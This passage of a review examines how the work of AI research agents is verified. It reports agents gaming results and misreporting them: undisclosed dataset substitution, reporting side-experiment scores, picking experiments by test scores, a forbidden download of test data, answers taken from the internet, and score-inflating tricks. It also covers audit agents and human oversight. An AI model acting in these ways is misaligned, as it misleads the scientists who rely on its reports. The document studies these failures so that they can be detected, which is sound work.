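The situation may be worse, because Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs. The rows on selection and novelty are also rough. A second coder, who read only the abstracts of ten systems, agreed with the first 90% of the time on released material but only 60% of the time on selection and novelty. People who run an agent themselves can check its work more easily, since they can save the whole trace from the start.

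### Which data the agent used

An agent may use data it should not, or ignore data it should use. Both happened on Queen and colleagues' protein-mutation task. Kosmos took the answers from the internet, while Sakana AI's The AI Scientist v2 did not use the supplied data and often built its methods on synthetic data. Its protein predictions correlated slightly negatively with the laboratory measurements. On a second task, classifying variable stars, it reached 63% balanced accuracy, against 84% for a model using features designed by experts. Sakana's system normally finds its own datasets, and Queen and colleagues had to adapt it to fixed ones. The failure may therefore partly reflect a poor fit between system and task.

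Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed experiments to isolate faults of this kind in two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. They invented a task that neither system could have encountered in training, which was to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

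To study how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled them for each run, and asked the systems to pick four. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty groups. Without those scores, the figure was 18%. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, took the first four datasets on the list. Neither pattern requires intent to deceive, but the resulting paper would contain four benchmarks and no sign that the choice was arbitrary.

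Another experiment tested whether systems peek at the test answers. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so that even a system that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would mean that something had gone wrong. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample or with one it had generated itself, rather than peeking at the answers, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither.

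The people running the agent can record the number of rows and a digital fingerprint of each file they supply, then compare them with those of the files the final analysis loaded. This simple check would have exposed most of the cases above.

### Rerunning the code

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five research agents, one of which was their own. The agents worked on five problems in computer engineering, such as dividing language models among graphics processors and cutting the cost of moving data between clouds. The auditors reran each submitted program with the official scoring software and compared the score with the one in the paper, allowing for random variation. They left one problem out of this check because its score depends on the speed of the machine.

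| System | Papers whose score held up on rerunning | Papers whose described method matched the code | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |

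Scores failed for several reasons. In four of its seven failures, The AI Scientist v2 reported a number from a side experiment instead of the program it submitted. One of these papers reported 25.39 when the submitted program scored 22.79, though another understated its score. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs depended on files that were missing when the auditors ran them. DeepScientist's only failure was a paper that treated a cost as a score to maximize, so the option with the highest cost looked best.

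Rerunning an agent's code cannot show whether its score is legitimate. One task was to arrange a table so that a language model could reuse as much earlier computation as possible. AI-Researcher's program raised the score by moving values between columns within each row, which ruined the table. Rerunning that program would give the same high score. DeepScientist used the same trick in one paper, and only two of the five AI judges who read the code objected, too few for the audit to count it. Someone therefore has to read the code that produces the main result, particularly when the result is surprisingly good.

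Meng and colleagues tested rival systems against a standard they had designed their own system to meet. They also had to modify the rivals to fit the tasks, and they changed The AI Scientist v2 so much that they advise against comparing it with the others on whether the method matches the code. But people confirmed every score and reference that the software flagged, so the list of errors is more reliable than the ranking of systems.

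### Tracing each claim to a result

Even a reproducible number may not support the sentence it appears in. AutoResearchClaw wrote its papers without access to the logic of its own code, and one paper described an elaborate search procedure although the program applied a simple penalty. ScientistOne's only mismatch was similar. The paper credited a language model with guiding the search, but the program never called one.

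Software can do much of this tracing if the agent records where each number came from. ScientistOne links every number to a line in its experimental log. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 matched their lines, and most of the 12 mismatches were due to errors in the checking program, such as reading a graphics card's memory size as a result. Statements that interpret the numbers are harder to check and more often wrong.

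To audit Kosmos, Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three of its reports. The experts tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or looked for support in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% of the statements to be supported.

| Type of statement | Supported |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
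| Finding from the literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Synthesis, which interprets results and literature together | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, the low observed rate fits the evaluators' complaint that Kosmos makes overly strong claims. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

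A typical run produces three or four narratives of about 25 claims each, so at the audited error rate a reader should expect 15 to 20 wrong statements. Readers who cannot check every claim should start with the syntheses, which are usually the reason for reading the report. The true error rate may be higher, because Kosmos's developers ran the audit and picked the reports. The audit also did not cover whether Kosmos had chosen sensible analyses.

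Agents may misinterpret results because they do not use the evidence they gather. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a sample of the traces, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and linked the steps that depended on each other. In 68% of these traces, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis without designing a test of it, and it revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

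The labels seem sound, since they agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time on a sample of 25 traces. The models are a bigger concern, because GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B are all well behind those now in use. Ignoring evidence also does not always lead to a wrong answer. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in routine workflows, where they performed best. Many outputs in a routine simulation need no response, but an ignored reading in the ion task may be the one that rules out the agent's answer.

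Ríos-García and colleagues also concluded that the software around a model hardly matters. It accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* reports a different result from BiomniBench-DA, a benchmark that grades the whole course of an analysis on 100 tasks from published biomedical papers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.9 out of 100 in one software environment and 73.3 in another, a larger gap than the one between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two fairly simple setups, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, a model's error rate in one environment is a poor guide to its performance in another.

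*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether an answer depends on the data. Agents answered questions about gene activity in cells, using datasets that the researchers then altered. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the cells and renaming the genes, altered the answers no more often than a plain rerun did. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They noticed that the evidence was missing but did not act on it. Reversing the evidence also often left the answer unchanged, and most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents were probably relying on biology their models had learned in training.

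People can use this test on their own projects by scrambling the variable that is supposed to matter, rerunning the agent, and checking whether it reaches the same conclusion. If it does, the conclusion did not come from the data.

### Counting the analyses

A result is much less convincing if it is the best of twenty analyses than if it is the only one the agent ran. If there is no real effect, a single test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false positive one time in twenty, while twenty independent tests give at least one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Analyses of the same dataset overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a reader cannot judge it without knowing how many analyses the agent ran.

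Agents make this old problem worse because they can run another analysis with almost no effort. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis produced many defensible analyses that reached meaningfully different conclusions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents assigned different personas explored different sets of analyses, and that many of their final reports passed a methodological review. Each report could look reasonable by itself because a reviewer saw only the agent's final analysis.

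The evidence on whether agents favour flattering results is mixed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told two coding agents to pick, from the defensible approaches, the one whose result was closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, which could be chance. The instruction did affect the first agent's verdicts. In one run, the agent loosened the threshold for significance to accommodate a p-value of 0.10.

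Newer models also differ from each other. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents looked for the most statistically compelling result in data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it reselected its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it did not search for a result is therefore weak evidence. The paper proposes running an agent repeatedly to estimate its selectivity, then correcting the result. This takes more computing but does not rely on the agent's own account.

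In one of two tests of selection, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid accuracy scores for their shapes task, one based on shape and one on colour, and altered the test labels so that one score looked worse. The systems did not favour the better-looking score, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when the colour-based score came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used measures of its own choosing instead.

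The other test examined which experiment a system reports. Luo and colleagues ranked sets of five candidate experiments by their training and validation scores, which researchers may legitimately use to choose. They then reversed the test scores, so the worst candidate had the best test score. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the top-ranked candidate 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the worst 49% of the time, up from zero. Agent Laboratory shifted less, picking the top-ranked candidate 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%. Both systems' selection mechanisms had access to the test scores, so the reported result would partly reflect luck.

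A reader of the finished paper cannot see any of this, because the paper reports only the selected result and the others are in the log. To measure how much the log helps, Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find four kinds of fault in sets of 200 projects, half of them faulty. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

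The setup was artificial because some of the faults had been inserted by hand, and the model also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were faulty, fewer than one in four of the projects it flagged would be faulty. Its flags could help a person decide where to look but not whether to reject the work. Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code with any paper that an agent wrote. Most of the teams in Ding and colleagues' survey have not released enough to meet that requirement.

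Researchers running their own project should commit to a main analysis before the agent sees the results, and have it log every alternative. Agents also make it easy to run all the reasonable analyses and plot their estimates together in a specification curve. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* recommends publishing this curve with every AI-generated analysis, along with the exact prompts, because asking an agent to find supporting evidence can change its answer.

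### Testing the conclusion on new data

Testing a finding on new data shows whether the pattern exists outside the dataset in which the agent found it. Kosmos studied why certain neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, are vulnerable to ageing. It found that these neurons lose activity in a family of genes called flippases, which help keep a molecular "eat me" signal on the inside of the cell. Mitchener and colleagues checked this in another research group's mouse data and saw the same trend with smaller changes, which they suspect reflect a difference in measuring technique. One would also expect a smaller effect when a search picks out the strongest of many patterns, since the strongest usually looks strong partly by chance.

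Mitchener and colleagues checked another Kosmos finding by giving their data-analysis agent the same dataset and the exact claim, that a group of proteins starts to decline 3.47 times faster after a particular point in the disease. Five separate runs all supported it. This rules out a slip in the original code, but if the sample of ten cases was unusual, all five runs would have reproduced the same chance result. They also tested the finding on a separate public dataset, which is the more valuable check.

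A new test dataset may also overlap with the data used to develop a model. Queen and colleagues worked with an astronomer and their agent on a model that estimates the distance of galaxies, then tested it on a separately constructed sample. Of the test galaxies, 26.7% had also appeared in the agent's development data, because both samples drew on the same surveys. Leaving those galaxies out did not change the ranking of the models. Comparing identifiers before the test would let researchers remove such overlap.

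If no second dataset exists, people can set aside part of the first before the agent starts. For the protein task, Queen and colleagues withheld whole stretches of each protein, because a model can guess a mutation's effect from its neighbours. They chose each agent's best model using only its internal reports, then scored that model on the withheld data. In a single session, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 produced a model with a correlation of −0.096, worse than guessing. The 0.530 mentioned earlier also came from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, but with software that kept prompting it to continue. Without the withheld data, readers would have had only each agent's own account of its performance.

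### Verifying the citations

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with a wrong title, author, year, journal or link. In the study's procedure, the checker first looks up the reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign, and compares the registered details with the ones the AI gave. If the DOI fails, the checker tries the link and then searches for the title. Software can do most of this, so there is little reason to skip any reference.

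Invented references come mainly from agents that write their bibliographies from memory. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher worked this way, and 21% and 9% of their references, respectively, did not exist. ScientistOne and The AI Scientist v2 retrieved their references from a database and invented none. Scripps AI Enablement describes a similar result for Robin, a biomedical research agent that invented far more citations when its developers removed its literature-search agents.

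AutoResearchClaw's three bad references had a different cause. All three were the same entry, which gave a real paper an informal title. The entry came from a list of important papers that the developers had compiled by hand, and the software automatically added it to papers on related topics. A database lookup would have caught the error, but a reviewer looking only for signs that an AI had invented the reference might have missed it.

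Papers written by people also contain invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that more than 146,932 of them appeared in papers in four large repositories in 2025, and finds that some carry over from the preprint to the published version. An agent that searches the literature may then pick them up.

Checking that a cited paper exists is easier than checking that it supports the claim. Kosmos attaches a source to every statement, yet the experts still refuted 5 of the 28 literature statements they examined. First Proof's referees found real papers cited for theorems they did not contain. Someone who knows the field should open the few sources that the main conclusion depends on and find the supporting passage in each.

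### Experiments in a laboratory

Copying the files isn't enough to rerun a physical experiment, and a measurement often needs as much interpretation as a dataset. The best-known dispute concerns the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mix and heat powders to make new materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) first reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous work.

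The robots identified their products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern, and in Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Leeman and colleagues questioned whether the automated refinement was reliable and pointed out that it neglected compositional disorder, in which different elements share positions in the crystal at random instead of each having its own. A powder that seems to match a new ordered compound may therefore be a known disordered one.

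The journal has since published Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction*, in which a manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The amended paper counts 36 compounds from 57 targets. It also explains that "novel" meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and drops the word from the original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The automated identification was right in most cases, so the critics' broader point about novelty has held up better than their doubts about the refinement. But people had to check the work to establish both, long after the 17-day run had ended.

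The A-Lab's more recent work includes human review of automated analysis. *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of 1,035 samples from the laboratory, includes 1,950 automated refinements. Human experts redid the ones they judged incorrect and gave each refinement a quality score. They still could not reliably identify a small fraction of the candidate materials because the reference databases are incomplete.

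Establishing that a material is new remains difficult for everyone in the field. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) reports an attempt to make 34 materials that databases predicted to be stable or nearly so. Only three formed an ordered structure of the predicted kind that nobody had reported before. A fourth had a new structure, but its composition had been in the literature since 1974. The paper also describes a compound proposed by a generative model, though chemists had made its disordered form in 1971. A material can be missing from the standard crystal database without being new. Powder diffraction can reveal disorder only if someone fits both an ordered and a disordered model to the data.

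*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends confirming each product with an independent type of measurement, and counting attempted, reported and confirmed materials separately. The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory, used its diffraction results to refine its recipes, so a wrong identification could distort the choice of the next experiment as well as inflate the final count. An expert who checks the first few diffraction patterns while the robots are still working can correct the software before it interprets many more.

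## Choosing who checks: experts, peer reviewers or other AI systems

Checking an agent's work can take longer than the agent took to produce it, so people have to decide who should check it. They can ask an expert who works with the project and can open its files. They can submit the work to peer reviewers, who are usually experts from outside the project. Or they can use another AI system, which may read only the paper or search the agent's whole trace.

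| Checker | What it tends to catch | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with access to the files | Wrong assumptions about the subject, analyses that do not fit the question | Hours to weeks of scarce attention for each project | Tires, trusts fluent text, cannot read a long trace |
| Peer reviewers | Weak arguments, missing comparisons, unimportant questions | Several people for each paper, and months of waiting | Disagree with each other, and usually see the paper but not the run behind it |
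| AI system that reads the paper | Inconsistent numbers and faulty methods that are visible on the page | From under a cent to about $50 a paper, plus the time to read its comments | Raises false alarms, and misses what the paper leaves out |
| Audit agent that searches the trace | Claims that the project's own records contradict | Computing, plus keeping a full trace | Can pass a report that faithfully describes a bad method |

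### What peer review has shown

In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, Sakana AI and its academic partners submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means a weak accept, and would very probably have been accepted. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned, and published an account of the system in *Nature* in 2026.

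Sakana AI's announcement accurately calls the papers unedited and fully AI-generated, but it doesn't mention that people selected them. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, people picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right. Without this selection, the system would still have written the same three papers, but they would have been mixed in with others that nobody submitted. The result therefore shows what the system can produce when people select from its outputs, but not how good its typical paper is.

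The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Its theme was negative results, which suited a paper about a method that did not work. The team's researchers judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the conference's. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, says in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could get one in three papers accepted at such a venue.

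The low price of AI-written papers is a bigger concern for peer review than their quality. Jeff Clune, one of the developers of the AI Scientist, told Scientific American that the system took up to 15 hours and about $140 to produce a paper. Another system, FARS, wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. At three reviews each, those papers would need about 500 reports. The main ICLR conference does not allow purely AI-written submissions, but conferences and journals have no reliable way to detect them.

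A single verdict also depends heavily on who gives it, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 two committees independently reviewed 882 papers and disagreed on 203 (23.0%). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%.

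Some of those disagreements concerned borderline papers, and treating them as agreements lowers the figure to 16.0%. The committees agreed least about which papers deserved special presentation. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Much of the disagreement was probably about merit rather than errors. Still, the organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of flaws they considered fatal.

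Mistakes also get through peer review. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that searched papers from leading AI conferences and journals for objective mistakes. Human experts examined 316 of its findings and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Most were minor, but some could affect how readers interpret the results. Acceptance is therefore a weak reason to trust a machine-written paper, and the reviewers' comments are usually more useful than their decision.

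### How AI reviewers compare with human ones

The most detailed comparison of human and AI reviewers comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI agents review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had supported it well enough.

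| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human but fewer trivial criticisms. Part of that advantage may come from the instructions, which limited each agent to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. A reviewer limited to five points will drop the weakest, so the limit seems more likely to help the AI systems in a comparison of percentages, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for them.

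Which human reviews a paper matters as much as whether the reviewer is a human or an AI. The best and worst human reviewers of a paper were 13 points apart on correctness, and GPT-5.2 was 6 points behind the best. The raters picked the best human after reading the reviews, but an editor has to choose reviewers before any reviews are written.

The AI reviewers often did not know the conventions of small subfields, lost track of material spread over long supplementary files, and exaggerated minor issues. A method that looks wrong to an outsider may be standard practice in a specialty, so an expert should look at an AI reviewer's criticism before anyone acts on it.

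Planting errors in papers can measure how many a reviewer misses, which ratings of its criticisms do not show. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, at about 30 cents a paper. Of the commercial tools, Refine.ink caught 57 at about $50 a paper and Reviewer3 caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

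The seven errors that nobody caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the study was pre-registered and that it reported every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the best. A careful referee would ask about this, but none of the systems flagged it.

The cost in dollars is also misleading because it leaves out the time someone spends reading the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to catch 71 errors. At five minutes per comment, a person would need more than four hours per paper. The original papers had unknown faults of their own, so Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right, and the share of false alarms is unknown.

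Results also vary widely between products. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers, in which the two strongest systems detected between 61% and 81% of the planted errors. Two open-weight reviewers tuned for machine-learning papers detected less than 3%, even in that field. Planting a few errors in a familiar paper is therefore a sensible test before choosing a reviewing tool.

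AI systems are less useful for the final decision. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer, which combines five reviews by OpenAI's o4-mini, seems to match human reviewers at predicting which papers a conference accepted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66% on papers from 2025. This was the same as when one NeurIPS committee's decisions were used to predict the other's.

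But the human committee and the Automated Reviewer err in opposite directions. The human committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee had rejected, while the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, more than half of the papers the Automated Reviewer accepted would be ones the conference had rejected. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations were also lenient. AI reviews are better used to list possible problems than to approve papers for publication.

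### Checking the trace instead of the paper

An audit agent has an advantage over any reader of the finished paper, because it can compare each claim with the records behind it. To test how much this helps, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying variable stars and had Claude models falsify 25 of them, for example by inflating a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never took place. They did this five times with different selections. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

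They scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision (the share of its accusations that are right) and recall (the share of the false claims that it finds).

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The score is high only if both rates are high. An auditor that finds 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly flags one true claim scores 0.96. An auditor that flags all 50 claims as false finds every false claim but is right only half the time, so it scores 0.67.

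With the full trace, the auditor scored 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268, which is lower than it would have scored by accusing every claim. If all its accusations were correct, 0.268 corresponds to finding about four of the 25 false claims. Only a firm verdict of "misrepresented" counted as a detection, and the auditor could seldom justify one without the trace, because a plausible false claim often looks just like a true one until someone checks it against the data.

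The organisation of the trace also mattered. The same auditor did worse on the records of Kosmos and of a simple coding agent, which scatter the evidence over notebooks and logs. One Kosmos claim was falsified by raising the share of stars with data in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they opened just pointed to another file. Deletions were again hard to spot, and all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the coding agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it.

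This experiment tests whether a report matches its records, not whether the science is right. Half of the claims were false, so a larger share of the accusations would be false alarms on an honest report. The same team built the system and the test.

A second experiment tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. The team planted 36 errors in a paper about an earlier stage of the protein-mutation project and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to find errors in it. Four of them, chosen at random, received the paper and the code. The other four also received the agent's stored records and an audit agent they could question.

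| | Paper and code | Audit agent as well |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Queen and colleagues summarise this as 14 times as many errors. Each group had four people, and the first group found only one error, so finding one more would have halved the ratio. The difference is still large enough that the audit agent probably helped.

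It is harder to say what made the difference. The first group had no detailed records and was forbidden to use any AI tool, while the other had both detailed records and an AI assistant. An ordinary coding assistant might have found many of the same errors in the code. The experiment also did not test the audit agent alone, so it does not show what the people added. The planted errors were mismatches between the paper and the project's files, which an audit agent is built to find. Even with the agent's help, people found about a tenth of them in the hour.

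The audit agent also made mistakes that people corrected. In one case, it reported an inconsistency in a paper, then withdrew the claim when a participant pointed to a figure in that paper. Someone who had copied its findings without checking would have reported a false error.

Outside the experiments, an audit agent exposed DiscoveryAgent's forbidden download of protein test data. It noticed that the model was using stored predictions and traced them to the download. Rerunning the final code would probably not have revealed this. After the repair, the team used audit agents again to confirm that the later rounds were clean. An auditor that missed a second download would also have reported those rounds as clean, so blocking the web addresses was the stronger safeguard.

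Journals and outside reviewers can seldom run such an audit, because most developers do not publish their traces.

### Whether people can still oversee the work

An audit agent is of little use if the person questioning it has stopped thinking critically. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare times they must take over.

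Evidence on over-trust comes from several fields. People take fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer is accurate. They tend to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who approve many requests in a row stop reading them.

The evidence on loss of skill includes studies in which professionals who relied on automated aids became less vigilant. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. This result is preliminary and provides little evidence about whether those people could check somebody else's essay.

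They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write smooth summaries. This is a prediction, not a measured effect.

The paper is a review and an argument, and none of the studies it relies on followed scientists who supervised research agents for months. There is also some evidence against its argument, since the human checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues tested did prevent bad papers. But that experiment was short, and skill loss would take longer to appear.

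Developers of audit tools reply that people fail because they have too much to read. If software organises the records and finds the relevant passage, a scientist can focus on judgement. The second audit experiment supports this for people new to the project working for one hour. DiscoveryAgent also lets scientists consult the auditor before choosing each hypothesis, which gives them a reason to understand the earlier results.

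Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough. An explanation can itself be wrong, or can persuade people to accept a conclusion they should have questioned, and no interface cures fatigue or replaces missing expertise. They recommend changes in how organisations work:

- Reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's.
- They regularly do some of the underlying work without AI, to keep their skills.
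- They take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- Nobody approves work whose approval would benefit them.
- Managers occasionally plant a known error, and treat a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs rest or training.

The two positions are compatible because audit tools can improve today's reviews even if the reviewers who depend on them can get worse over a year. The easiest protection is for scientists to note which results look doubtful before they open the audit. They can then compare their list with the agent's and see what it missed.

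### Whether AI checkers share the agents' blind spots

Researchers often worry that an AI checker will miss the same errors as the agent it checks, especially when both run on the same model. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, give this as a reason to keep human experts in charge. Their software helps people decide which of FARS's papers to read, but it relies partly on scores from an AI reviewer. About three quarters of the 103 papers they analysed scored between 5 and 6, so the score alone did little to separate them.

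The clearest case of an unreliable checker is a model that grades itself. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when checking its own work. GPT-4 is long out of date, but more recent tests suggest the same problem. Litvak ran the same general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the repeat runs turned up no additional errors.

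Different AI models also tend to make similar criticisms. When Kim and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another, two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs and two humans in 3%. This overstates the contrast, because human reviews are about twice as long, which leaves more pairs that cannot match. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the criticisms that the human reviewers made. They commented on 83% of the same parts of the paper, but often made a different point. An editor who replaced a human panel with an AI panel would lose about half of the humans' criticisms.

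Other results suggest that the overlap is only partial. In Litvak's test, pooling the general-purpose models raised the number of planted errors caught from 71 to 91. In Kim and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and the scientists judged about 82% of those correct. In Queen and colleagues' first experiment, an OpenAI model detected falsifications that Claude had written into a Claude-based agent's report.

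Litvak's figures allow a rough test of whether the systems miss errors independently. Of 100 errors, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caught 71, 60 and 42, and the two commercial tools caught 57 and 30. If their misses had been unrelated, all five would have missed about two errors (0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43 × 0.70 ≈ 0.02), but seven escaped every system in the study. The systems may share a weakness in noticing missing information, but some errors may be hard for any reader, and no human reviewers took the test.

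These results suggest using an AI checker from a different company than the agent's model, and giving a checker access to the trace rather than getting a second opinion on the paper. They do not support adding as many reviewers as possible. The eleven setups that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many were duplicates, and a person faced with that many comments will stop reading carefully long before the end.

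Omissions need a different approach, because a reviewer has to know what should have been there. People can prepare a list of questions in advance, such as how many analyses the agent ran, which data it excluded, and whether anyone chose the main analysis before seeing the results. An audit agent can look up the answers in the trace, and an expert can then decide whether they are acceptable in the field.

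## Setting and testing the level of supervision

Checking an agent's work takes time, so the people responsible need to know whether they are checking too little or too much. They can look at autonomy scales, how often people intervene, errors found after acceptance, how many planted errors reviewers catch, and trials that remove a human checkpoint. Each of these leaves something out, but some provide numbers for a simple calculation of whether a review is worth the time it takes.

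### Autonomy scales

Grading automation by level comes from engineering. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation are a later example.

Scales for AI agents differ in what they grade. Ding and colleagues grade how much of a project the system does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades the user's role, and Zimmer and colleagues grade the AI's role. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates how far current AI automates each of more than 60 tasks in AI research. The table lists the four scales in that order.

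| Level | What the system does | The user's role | The AI's role | How far AI automates a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assists only | Not used | None | Not at all |
| 1 | Searches and codes while a person directs | Operator | Consultant | Marginally |
| 2 | Completes one stage | Collaborator | Typist | Assists |
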